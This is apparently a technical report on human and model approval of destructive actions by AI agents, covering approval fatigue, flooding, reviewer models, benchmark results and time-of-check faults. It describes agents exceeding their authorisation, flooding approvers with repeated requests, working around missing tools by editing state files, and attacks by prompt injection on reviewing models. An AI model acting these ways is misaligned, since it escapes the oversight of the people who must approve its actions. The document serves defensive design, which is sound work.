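Most of the improvement came from giving people the information at all, and it is uncertain whether organising it helped further. After adjustment for differences such as workflow length, the ledger reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The evidence that the ledger saved time is slightly stronger. It saved about 5.4 seconds per decision, with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0 seconds.

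With the extra information, people refused more harmless requests, and those with the log or the ledger reported a much higher workload than those with the short description. The ledger also didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with either version. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files. But the numbers are small, and the researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance.

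The ledger's statements were always correct in this experiment, but a real program would miss some violations. The researchers tested their program separately on 120 points in a workflow at which the next action would break a rule. It recognised 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It detected 86.2% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, but 60.0% without the record of where data came from and 63.8% when it could observe only part of the agent's activity. An approver who trusts the statements will probably approve the violations that the program misses.

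For a storage broker, a simpler version that doesn't track data through files would help. The broker records every change it makes for the agent, so the approval card for a volume can list the changes made to it, such as "Detached from production on Monday at the request of storage-cleanup." This requires the agent to detach volumes through the broker too.

The researchers suggest that the program should decide the clear cases and send the "unknown" ones to a person, stating what evidence is missing. This would be reasonable for sharing a document, because the approver can open the file and check it. But if the request is to delete a production volume, the broker should refuse until someone has found the missing facts, as it does when a lookup fails.

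### Forty requests a day

The following calculation is an illustration that uses the study's rates. Suppose an approver gets 40 requests a day, of which 2 are harmful.

| | Short description | Organised ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent deciding | 40 × 16.3 s ≈ 11 minutes | 40 × 33.2 s ≈ 22 minutes |
| Harmful requests approved | 2 × 0.550 = 1.1 | 2 × 0.242 ≈ 0.5 |
| Harmless requests refused | 38 × 0.083 ≈ 3.2 | 38 × 0.142 ≈ 5.4 |

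Eleven more minutes of work would prevent about 0.6 harmful actions a day, which is worthwhile if each could destroy a company database. But even with the better interface, a harmful request would get through about every two days. That is too often for production data, so approval can't be the only protection.

If two people had to approve each request and their mistakes were independent, the number of harmful approvals would fall to 2 × 0.242² ≈ 0.12 a day, or about one every eight or nine days. Together they would spend 44 minutes and refuse about 10 of the 38 harmless requests. In practice their mistakes wouldn't be independent, because both would see the same card, and a fact missing from it could mislead them both. The two approvers should therefore have different knowledge. For example, one could be the volume's owner and the other someone who knows the task.

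The study's rates may not hold in a real workplace. Half of its requests were harmful, so participants had good reason to be suspicious of each one. In the illustration, one request in 20 is harmful, and in most companies the share is presumably much lower. Someone who approved all 40 requests without reading them would be right 38 times, or 95% of the time, compared with 80.8% for participants using the ledger. A colleague who approves everything can therefore look reliable for weeks. When harmful requests are rare, people will probably approve a larger share of them than the study suggests, and refuse a smaller share of the harmless ones. The volunteers also had nothing at stake and decided on only 12 requests, too few to show how attention changes after hundreds.

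### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. This figure alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue because, as Anthropic notes, most of the prompts are probably for safe commands.

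A test with commands known to be dangerous is more informative. Hyrax, a blog, reports that in Anthropic's comparison of human and automated review, testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At the average rate, 1.7 of the 2 harmful requests in the illustration would get through each day. These figures are second-hand, and Anthropic was making the case for a feature that replaces most of the prompts. Still, they are much worse than the results from 12 decisions about invented scenarios, and they come from a setting closer to a developer's normal work.

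Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, and infers that developers read plans carefully but click through individual prompts. The comparison isn't exact, because people may reject plans for reasons of taste. Still, it is another reason to put related deletions on a single card, since people seem more willing to think about a whole task than about each of its many steps.

Yu and colleagues looked for the same effect over months. They followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten code submissions from AI agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The submissions did not become shorter. In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June,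 so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation, but they have no measure of the code's quality. The agents received updates during the period, and if their code got better, approving more of it was right. The fall in comments is weaker evidence than it seems, because a reviewer who approves a change has less to comment on than one who asks for corrections. The study shows that people's standards, the code, or both changed, but not how much each contributed.

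Practitioners themselves report fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* combines 18 interviews with a survey of 115 software practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, who could choose more than one answer, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said they read nothing when work was due in three hours. People tend to overstate their own care, so the share who read requests carefully is probably lower than reported.

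Other results from the same survey are more encouraging for a broker that asks only about destructive actions. Of the respondents, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 69.2% said they are less likely to allow a deletion than other actions. One interviewee questions the reason for each deletion and prefers to carry out justified ones personally. This extra care is useful only if deletions stand out. An approver who gets the card for vol-81 after 30 prompts about reading files may spend the same two seconds on it as on the others.

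The researchers also warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference, since people may approve because they are tired or facing a deadline. A broker that learns from past approvals would then turn those decisions into a permanent rule.

### When more questions make things worse

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models how fatigue affects the number of requests a company should send to people. In the model, the reviewer's reliability after ℓ requests is

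r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous request up to the 25th, 70% at the 40th and only 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, many deliberately hard to judge. A model gave each action a risk score, and every action above a threshold went to the reviewer. With C = 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer was sent every action. At the best threshold, 64% of all actions went to the reviewer and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. For a reviewer with twice the capacity, the best share of actions to send was 72%.

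As Turan says, the model has a best point below 100% because it assumes that reviewers tire. Nobody has fitted the curve to real people, so a company can't use the percentages to decide how many cards to send. The model does show that a needless card takes up the reviewer's time and also leaves less attention for the next one.

Sending fewer approval requests helps only if the remaining ones are important. Kodathala and colleagues simulated sessions in which fatigue made the user more likely to approve after each prompt. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the broker asked about everything, in 62% when it never asked, and in 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. That last policy did best overall, but most of its failures were actions it allowed without asking. Changing the assumed rate of fatigue changed how the policies ranked.

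A company can measure how well its own approvers review requests. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, checking long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers how their approval rate has changed alongside later defects. A broker could also occasionally send a test request to delete a dummy volume that its records mark as production. Approvers should know about these tests, and the broker must make sure that approving one deletes nothing. The tests would raise the share of requests that deserve a refusal and show whether approvers are still reading the requests.

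### Letting users decide in advance

Letting users set their own rules before the agent starts can also reduce prompts. Yan tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

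One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model had reviewed the actions in advance. It allowed eight and sent ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Design | Excess actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time |
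|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 60% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| Model reviews first | 54% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| User's own rules | 40% | 10.9 | 129 s |

The users' own rules gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, the share of excess actions they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than with approval of each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than with the model's review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the difference from approving each action remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but the time saved was too small to be reliable once Yan included setup time.

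People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the assistant made a request. They then approved 133 of the 199 excess actions they were asked about (67%), compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. For the permanent deletion of the timesheet, the rates were 59% and 35%. Only 15 excess actions ran automatically because of an "allow" rule.

Choosing "ask" was reasonable in many cases. A rule of "never delete" would have blocked deletions that the task required, and "always allow" would have let the agent delete the timesheet. But people also chose "ask" when a firm answer would have worked. None of the tasks required reading private information, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask" for it and only 10 chose "never". They didn't know which requests would come, and "ask" let them decide later. This fits their earlier answers, when they judged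 two examples in each category before the simulation. In 66 of the 140 cases they answered the two differently, so no single firm rule would have suited both, and 53 of those became "ask" rules. In another 52 cases they had already answered "ask" to both.

It is less clear why they then approved so much. People who had set a category to "never" saw no prompts for it, so those who did see prompts may already have been more permissive. This can't explain the whole difference, because the rules group let through 60% of all excess actions even when its automatic blocks are counted as refusals. Perhaps people felt protected by the rules they had set, but participants weren't asked why. Participants in all three groups felt in control, including the group whose choices protected them least.

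The simulation involved no real money or data, and some of the excess actions were things a user might well want, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which almost everyone allowed. Approving an action outside the task is therefore not always a mistake, though it would be if the action were a deletion that affected someone else.

These results support letting the company and the data's owners, rather than the person who runs the agent, set a broker's rules for destructive actions. They also show that "ask" isn't a safe middle option between allowing and refusing, since asking usually ended in approval in Yan's study. That is a good reason to refuse some requests outright, as the storage policy does for the last backup.

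Yan suggests that a system could detect repeated decisions and propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm. This could work for messages to the same recipient. For deletions, the warning from *Let the Agent Do It?* seems more important, because the user may have clicked through the earlier requests out of fatigue and would be just as tired when confirming the rule.

### Flooding

An agent can also wear an approver down by asking repeatedly. This is known as flooding, and it doesn't require malice. An agent that treats each refusal as an obstacle may keep submitting slightly different versions of the same request. If the approver wrongly approves a harmful request with probability q, and each decision is independent, the probability that at least one of k requests gets through is

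1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

With q = 0.2, it is 20% for a single request, 49% for three and 99% for twenty.

Most agent software leaves this gap open. Kodathala and colleagues could measure flooding in seven of the ten runtimes they reviewed, and none of the seven limited the number of pending approvals. Their own broker has several limits:

- It shows one pending card per session and merges identical retries.
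- It accepts at most six calls per minute in each session.
- It allows each user at most three pending approvals across all sessions.
- It locks the requester out after three refusals.

Flooding succeeded every time against a simulated approver who sometimes missed details when these limits were absent, and in 45% to 60% of trials when they were in place. The limits reduce the number of chances, but the same imperfect approver still decides each remaining one. The approver's error rates were assumptions, so the exact figures matter less than the finding that flooding still succeeded about half the time under sensible limits.

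A storage broker can be stricter, because few tasks need many deletions in quick succession. It can count refusals by target and by task, so that starting a new session or sub-agent doesn't reset the count. The next card for vol-81 should show who has already refused this deletion and why, since that is the most useful information available to a second approver. After two refusals for the same volume, the broker can stop accepting requests to delete it until a person reopens the matter from outside the agent's session.

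Flooding with different requests is harder to prevent, because none of them is a retry. In Turan's simulation, a harmful request arrived after a long run of routine actions. When the policy sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the reviewer approved the harmful request 40% of the time after a run of 50. When the policy sent only 26%, the reviewer caught the harmful request until the run reached about 100 actions, then began to miss it. A daily cap on the number of cards per approver addresses this more directly. Once an approver reaches the cap, further deletions wait until the next day or go to a fresh approver.

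## Using a second model as the approver

A model can decide on a request within seconds at any hour, and it doesn't tire after fifty of them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used a model as the approver in their coding agents.

### Why developers moved approval to a model

Approval fatigue was one reason to use a second model as the approver, but many users were also avoiding the prompts altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI let it run any command beginning with "python" outside its sandbox, which permits almost anything.

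For users who skip the permission prompts, the alternative to a reviewing model was often no review at all. Anthropic calls its version, auto mode, a substantial improvement for them, but arguably a step back for anyone who checks every action carefully. A company that builds a broker for deletions is closer to the second group, so it should hold a reviewing model to a higher standard.

OpenAI released its version, Auto-review, in late April 2026. Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) it has been the built-in starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283.

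### What the reviewer reads and may decide

The two products differ mainly in what they send to the reviewer. The table combines Anthropic's description with OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most actions other than reading and editing files in the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or that otherwise need approval |
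| The reviewer reads | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | The same, plus tool outputs and the agent's visible messages |
| Withheld | The agent's prose and all tool outputs | The agent's hidden reasoning |
| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row or 20 in a session, then the user decides | 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, then the agent's turn ends |

In both products, the reviewer can approve or refuse an action. If it refuses, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than work around the refusal. In Codex, the user can then approve one retry of the exact action, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse. Claude Code never approves some actions in auto mode, such as sending secrets to an outside service, so users have to switch modes or run the command themselves.

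Anthropic withholds the agent's prose from the reviewer so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision, and withholds tool outputs because planted instructions usually arrive in them. In its tests, giving the reviewer both made it worse at catching agents that exceeded their task. But without them, the reviewer can't check where the agent got the name of a target. In the vol-81 case, it would see user-17's instruction to remove unused staging volumes and the call to delete vol-81, but nothing showing that production uses the volume. It might refuse because user-17 never named vol-81, but it would then have to refuse every other volume for the same reason.

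The reviewer in Codex would have the facts about production if the agent had looked them up, but it would also read any planted text in the other outputs. A broker can avoid this choice by giving the model only the request record, the facts the broker has looked up itself and the user's original instruction. The original instruction matters most when a sub-agent makes the request, because the orchestrator's instruction then takes the place of the user's message and every task looks authorised. Claude Code therefore reviews a task when the orchestrator delegates it and again when the results come back.

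### The developers' own error figures

Anthropic's March 2026 figures come from a two-stage reviewer that uses the same model for both stages. The first stage is a fast yes-or-no filter, instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the action before deciding.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real excessive actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
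| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column is based on 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees, and the second on only 52 real cases of an agent going too far. With so few cases, the true rate for both stages could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), but that request didn't authorise it to overwrite the project's history.

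The second stage makes sense for a coding agent, which may make hundreds of calls in a session. A broker that reviews a few deletions a day could do without it. Without the second stage, the broker would wrongly refuse about one harmless request in twelve but miss far fewer harmful ones.

In August, Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands, compared with the 13.6% that its paid testers had caught. Auto mode's block rate did not fall as sessions got longer. In a separate exercise with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, auto mode missed 12% of synthetic attacks. That share fell to 7% after Anthropic gave the reviewer more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public.

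Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. A model also did the grading.

OpenAI's figures from 30 April look similar. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals and asked the user after the other three. In synthetic tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of actions that exceeded the task and 99.3% of those caused by prompt injection.

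The second of these figures covers only running outside code, revealing secrets and uploading data. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering, it fell to 90.2%. They say that the reviewer allowed most of the missed actions because it rated them as not serious enough, and that the researchers often agreed. But how serious a deletion is depends on what the data is for, and a broker's policy should define that seriousness before any model gets the request.

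Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, down from 19.03% without it. It is hard to judge Anthropic's reviewer from this result, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models without it. The programmer Simon Willison would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's result. OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer.

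Neither developer relies on its reviewer alone. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and the company runs Codex inside a required sandbox with restricted network access, according to its *Running Codex safely*. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production.

### Independent tests

Auto mode did much worse in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on AmPermBench, a set of 128 prompts. Each prompt made the user's aim clear but left the target, extent or risk of the action unclear. In response, the agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

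Part of the reason is that 93 of the 253 actions were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. When the expected command-line tool was missing, agents often achieved the same effect by editing the files that recorded the system's state. In clean-up tasks, auto mode missed 92.9% of the excessive actions. A broker that controls every route to a deletion closes this gap, because editing a file doesn't give the agent permission to delete a volume.

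But among the 160 actions that reached the reviewer, it still missed 70.3% of the excessive ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to their deliberately ambiguous tasks and don't consider the figures contradictory. Their test dates from April, before the improvements Anthropic reported in August, so the current reviewer may do better. However, "Remove staging volumes that nobody uses" is ambiguous in the same way, so a company with a clean-up agent can expect the reviewer's error rate to be closer to AmPermBench's than to the rate for ordinary coding.

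A test from October suggests that better judgement alone wouldn't solve the problem. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 102 tasks in which a user asks for something ordinary, such as a database migration, and the project's own script also destroys a file. Each task has a harmless twin with the same request and command. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewing model in auto mode, harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 71.6% with no reviewer. The paper's own reviewer, when given no information about effects, reduced the harm to 17.6% but also blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. A reviewer that has only the text of the command has to treat both twins much the same.

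The Caper system first runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace without network access. It then gives the reviewer a short report of changed files, attempted connections and secrets read. Caper keeps the result if the reviewer approves and otherwise restores the earlier state. With this report, harm fell to 7.8% and wrongly blocked twins to 1.0%. When the model instead predicted the effects from the command and the files it used, harm also fell, but the model still blocked 61.8% of the twins. The median decision took 3.2 seconds.

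A broker can't test the deletion of vol-81 this way, because Caper can undo changes only inside its own container. For a storage service, the evidence has to come from looking up which environments use the volume. Wu and colleagues also didn't test attackers who adapt to the system, for instance by planting text that ends up in the report to the reviewer. A volume's name could also contain such text if the agent can edit it.

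### Fifteen models with and without the broker's card

Kodathala and colleagues measured how much a reviewing model's decisions depend on what it reads. They gave 23 harmful and 11 harmless requests to 15 models from nine vendors. Each request appeared in three forms: the agent's description alone, the broker's card with the agent's explanation, and the card without that explanation. Each model judged every form four times, for a total of 6,120 decisions.

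| What the model read | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| The broker's card | 0.98 | 0.16 |

The card helped every model. The worst model refused 90% of the harmful requests with the card, while the best refused 52% with the description alone. When the description left out the harmful part, such as a hidden extra recipient, no model could find it without the card. With the card, the hardest requests were those where a changed value looked plausible, and the models refused 88% of these. An approver who reads "vol-80" instead of "vol-81" faces the same difficulty.

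Most of the wrong refusals happened because the researchers had replaced the contents of messages with placeholder text, which appeared on the card. The placeholder was the stated reason for 88 of the 103 refusals of harmless requests. Without those 88, the rate of wrong refusals would have been 0.02. The placeholders explain little of the improvement on harmful requests, because the refusal rate for those would still be 0.92 if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss.

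The calls cost $8.48 in total, so price is no obstacle. But 33 of the answers were unusable, 19 of them because a provider's content filter blocked the reply. A broker should treat an unusable or late answer as no approval.

### Shared errors

A second check is worth less if it fails on the same requests as the first. Suppose a person misses 24% of harmful requests, as volunteers with the organised ledger did, and a model with the broker's card misses 2%. If both have to approve and their errors are independent, the share that gets through is

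0.24 × 0.02 = 0.0048, or about 0.5%.

If the person also misses everything the model misses, the share is 2%, and the person adds no protection. The real figure lies between these two unless each tends to catch what the other misses. The two rates come from different tests, so this calculation is only an illustration.

In Anthropic's comparison, auto mode and the testers made some of the same errors. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. It follows that both blocked 137 and both missed 110. The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed. If their errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, instead of 6. Adding the testers' refusals to auto mode's would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

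A reviewer model probably has more in common with the agent than a human reviewer does. The two may come from the same vendor or even be the same model, and the reviewer only gets a bad request after the agent has judged it reasonable, so it may make the same mistake. Tests that use harmful requests written by researchers can miss this effect, because no agent had to judge those requests reasonable first. Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of the real excessive actions but 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The two sets contain different kinds of action, so shared judgement is only one possible explanation for the difference.

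Using another vendor's model can reduce errors of judgement, but it doesn't supply missing facts. All 15 models approved the e-mail with the hidden extra recipient when they read the agent's description, but all refused it when they read the card. Asking one model several times helps even less, because repeated answers from the same model agreed on at least 91% of the requests. An error in the storage service's records could also mislead the agent, the reviewer and the owner. The money for a second reviewing model is probably better spent on a second source of facts, such as the production machines' own list of attached volumes.

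### Approving, or only refusing and passing on

The model's role matters as much as its accuracy. It can decide alone, approve the requests it judges safe and pass the doubtful ones to a person, or refuse those it judges bad and pass the rest to a person. The table applies the rates above to the earlier example of 40 requests a day, 2 of them harmful, assuming errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Cards for the person | Harmful requests that run | Harmless requests refused |
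|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 40 | 0.48 | 5.4 |
| Model alone | 0 | 0.04 | 6.1 |
| Model approves or passes on | 8 | 0.51 | 0.9 |
| Model refuses or passes on | 32 | 0.01 | 10.6 |

Letting the model either approve requests or pass them to the person saves the most work with the fewest wrong refusals, but it protects no better than the person alone. The model passes on nearly all the harmful requests, but the person misses a quarter of them. Similarly, in Yan's study, a model sent all seven excessive actions to the participants, who still let 46% through. In practice, the person might be more careful than the table assumes, because about a quarter of the eight cards would be harmful.

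The model alone does very well in the table only because its assumed miss rate is 2%. At the 70.3% miss rate from AmPermBench, about 1.4 of the 2 harmful requests would run each day. If the model could only refuse requests or pass them to a person, 0.34 would run each day, which is still fewer than with the person alone. A poor model in that role wastes time with wrong refusals but can't approve anything, even if planted text takes it over completely.

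This advantage depends on the person staying careful. With a 2% miss rate, only about one in 800 of the cards the model passes on would be harmful, and a person who knows that a model has already checked them may stop reading. The card therefore shouldn't mention that the model found no problem, and test requests become more important. The person also still gets 32 cards a day, so the model hardly relieves fatigue, and better rules are needed to reduce it.

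For a storage broker, it seems reasonable to let the model approve deletions that the service can undo and that interrupt nothing, such as a batch of unused staging volumes above the daily limit. For production volumes, it should only refuse requests or pass them to a person. For vol-81, the model would get the request record, which lists production, and the task, which covers only unused staging volumes. It would probably refuse and give the agent the reason. The agent would then go on to the next volume, and nobody would have to read a card. If user-17 thinks the refusal is wrong, they can ask for a human decision from outside the agent's session. If the model misses the conflict, the card still goes to the production team.

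## Running exactly what was approved

The broker may carry out a deletion minutes after the production team approves it, and the request, the target or the approval itself can change in the meantime. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, in which a program checks a condition and then acts as if it still holds after it has stopped being true.

The gap could affect vol-81 in a variation on the example. Suppose production moved its data to a new volume yesterday, so the storage service's records now link vol-81 only to staging. The volume was in use too recently to be deleted automatically, so the broker sends the request to the production team.

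| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent asks to delete vol-81 |
| 10:02 | The production team approves |
| 10:03 | The new volume fails, and an automatic rollback attaches vol-81 to production again |
| 10:04 | The broker is about to delete vol-81 |
| 10:05 | The approval expires |

Deleting vol-81 at 10:04 would take production down, even though the card was accurate when the team read it, the request hasn't changed and the approval is still valid.

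### Approvals that did not cover the action

Real products have had similar faults. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about approvals in the agent products Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw. The vendors have fixed all 17 faults.

In five of the 17 cases, something changed between the approval and the action. For example, an approved script had new contents by the time it ran, or the operator had tightened the policy while an approved action was waiting. In the other 12, the approval had never covered what the product did. In one, the approver saw a command without some of its arguments. In another, an approval for one machine also let the action run on a different machine.

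The two kinds of fault need different fixes. Rechecking the facts just before the action would catch a rewritten script, but not an approval that was too vague from the start. To fix that, the approval has to name the complete action. The vendors' labels reflect this difference, since they classified four of the five as time-of-check to time-of-use faults and none of the 12.

The numbers don't show how common either kind is, because thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw and Santos-Grueiro did the sorting. But the advisories show that vendors have repaired these faults piecemeal, with each fix adding a check of one fact, such as the script's contents or the machine's name.

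### What agent software checks by default

When an agent pauses for approval, its runtime usually saves the pending call and continues later. Kodathala and colleagues tested whether the call that then runs is the one the person approved. Their audit of ten runtimes covered eleven approval mechanisms, because two of the runtimes have two each and one has none. They could measure this property in eight of the eleven mechanisms.

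| Result | Mechanisms | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Passed (3) | OpenAI Agents SDK, AutoGen's code approval, MCP's Python kit | The approved call was the one that ran |
| Partial (1) | Google ADK | A program that resumes the run couldn't change the call, but one that can write to the saved session could |
| Failed (4) | LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI, a CrewAI approval hook | The call could change after approval without access to the saved session |

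The failure in CrewAI was minor. MCP's kit passed because the arguments never leave the server, but the question shown to the user can still describe them inaccurately.

Five of the seven testable mechanisms also failed to limit an approval to one use. When the runtime returned to an earlier saved state, it lost the record that the approval had been used, and the action ran twice. The approval had no identifier or expiry, so nothing outside the saved state recorded its use. The other two mechanisms avoided the problem by requiring a new approval for every call.

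These results are for the default features. A careful team can close several of the gaps itself, but it should test the version it runs. An earlier report found the fault in Agno up to version 3.0.9, but Kodathala and colleagues reproduced it in 3.1.3, the latest release they tested.

A runtime that preserves the approved call may still fail to detect changes elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro found that neither LangChain's approval feature nor the OpenHands SDK rereads the approval or any outside facts when an approved call runs. A broker should therefore treat the runtime's pause as a convenience for the user and keep its own record of what someone approved.

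### Tying the approval to one stored request

The test broker ASU prevents substitution by never taking the action from the agent a second time. For vol-81, its procedure would look like this:

1. The broker stores the request record and its digest. The agent receives only an identifier, say ap-204.
2. The production team's approval names the digest and the identifier and has an expiry time.
3. The agent returns with ap-204. If it also sends the call again and the digest differs, the broker refuses and runs nothing.
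4. The broker changes the approval's state from "approved" to "consumed".
5. The broker executes the stored request.

The fourth step has to be atomic, meaning that no other operation can come between its parts. Suppose the broker first reads that ap-204 is unused and then marks it as used. Two copies of the broker could both read "unused" before either writes, and both would go ahead. A database can combine the check and the change in one statement:

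```text
UPDATE approvals
SET state = 'consumed'
WHERE id = 'ap-204'
  AND state = 'approved'
  AND expires_at > now();
```

The broker continues only if this statement changed exactly one row. A second attempt changes none, because the state is no longer "approved". If the broker issues tokens instead of acting itself, the storage service has to record each token's identifier in the same transaction as the deletion and reject any token whose identifier it has already recorded.

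The check must also apply to every route by which an approval can arrive. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a design record from an open-source content-management project, describes a digest check that existed only in the code behind one approval page. A second interface gave its users no digest. If the component that executes the action does the check, it applies to approvals from every interface, including any added later.

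None of this protects vol-81 in the timeline above. The stored request is still "delete vol-81", and ap-204 is unused with a minute left. A short expiry limits how much can change, but a rollback takes only seconds. UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* give an approval 15 minutes and also have the program recheck, immediately before it acts, the facts that the person reviewed. If any of them has changed, the program stops and prepares a new request instead of reusing the old approval.

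For vol-81, the broker would repeat its lookups and put the results into a copy of the request record, keeping the original times. The 10:02 record listed only staging, but the 10:04 copy also lists production, so the digest differs and the broker refuses. The broker should run this check before it marks the approval as consumed, so that a failed lookup doesn't use up a good approval.

### Microsoft's ADR 0030

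Microsoft has adopted much of this procedure in its Agent Governance Toolkit, which the company's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) presents as open-source security software for running agents. The toolkit's developers explain major design choices, with their context and consequences, in architecture decision records (ADRs). On 13 September 2026, they accepted ADR 0030, which calls for an "action-bound, fail-closed approval protocol". "Action-bound" means that an approval is valid for one exact action, and "fail-closed" means that the action doesn't run if anything is missing or wrong.

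Kodathala and colleagues ran their attacks against the toolkit's implementation and judged it the strongest outside design they tested. Its digest covers the whole action, so a call altered after approval fails with an error. The software accepts each approval only once. If the policy requires a person's approval, a language model's advice can't replace it, which suits a broker whose reviewing model may only refuse requests or pass them on.

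Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records*, an index of the toolkit's earlier decisions, includes a rule that policy evaluation errors must also fail closed. A broker built on Cedar has to add that rule itself.

ADR 0030 leaves two problems to its users. It doesn't limit the number of requests, and in the test the software opened 50 pending approvals without refusing any. It also makes the application responsible for outside facts that the approval doesn't include, as Santos-Grueiro points out. A company that used it for vol-81 would have a guarantee that the broker deletes only vol-81, but would have to write its own check for the 10:03 rollback.

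### Retries when the outcome is unclear

A broker can reject every used token and still carry out an approved action twice. Suppose someone approves one $500 payment. The agent pays, but the bank's reply gets lost, so the agent assumes the payment failed and asks again. If the broker issues a new token for the same approval, the token passes the check because it hasn't been used, and the bank pays a second time. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this semantic replay in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*.

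In one study, models from three families attempted 282 high-risk actions, and each attempt had one of four unclear outcomes. The agents repeated the action with an equivalent second call in 39.8% of 10,152 runs.

| Unclear outcome | Runs with a repeated call |
|---|---|
| The confirmation got lost | 58% |
| The call timed out | 46% |
| The result was ambiguous | 31% |
| The agent delegated the task or restarted | 24% |

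Every run had an unclear outcome by design, so these figures don't measure how often agents repeat actions in normal work. But they show that repeating a call is an ordinary response to a lost reply, and any networked service will eventually lose one.

The repair is to keep track of the approval instead of the token, in a record that survives a crash. Xu and colleagues identify the approval by the action together with the confirmation, and the database accepts only one record for each such pair. For an approval that allows one use, the record passes through three states:

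1. **Issued.** The approval exists and nobody has used it. If the agent asks again, it gets this record back and not a new one.
2. **Prepared.** Before calling the outside service, the broker moves the record to this state and fixes a key for the call. Only one request can make the move.
3. **Committed.** The service has confirmed the action and returned the same key.

If the broker crashes after preparing the call, it finds the record when it restarts and repeats the call with the same key. An idempotent service, which stores the keys it receives, matches the repeated key and returns the first result without acting again.

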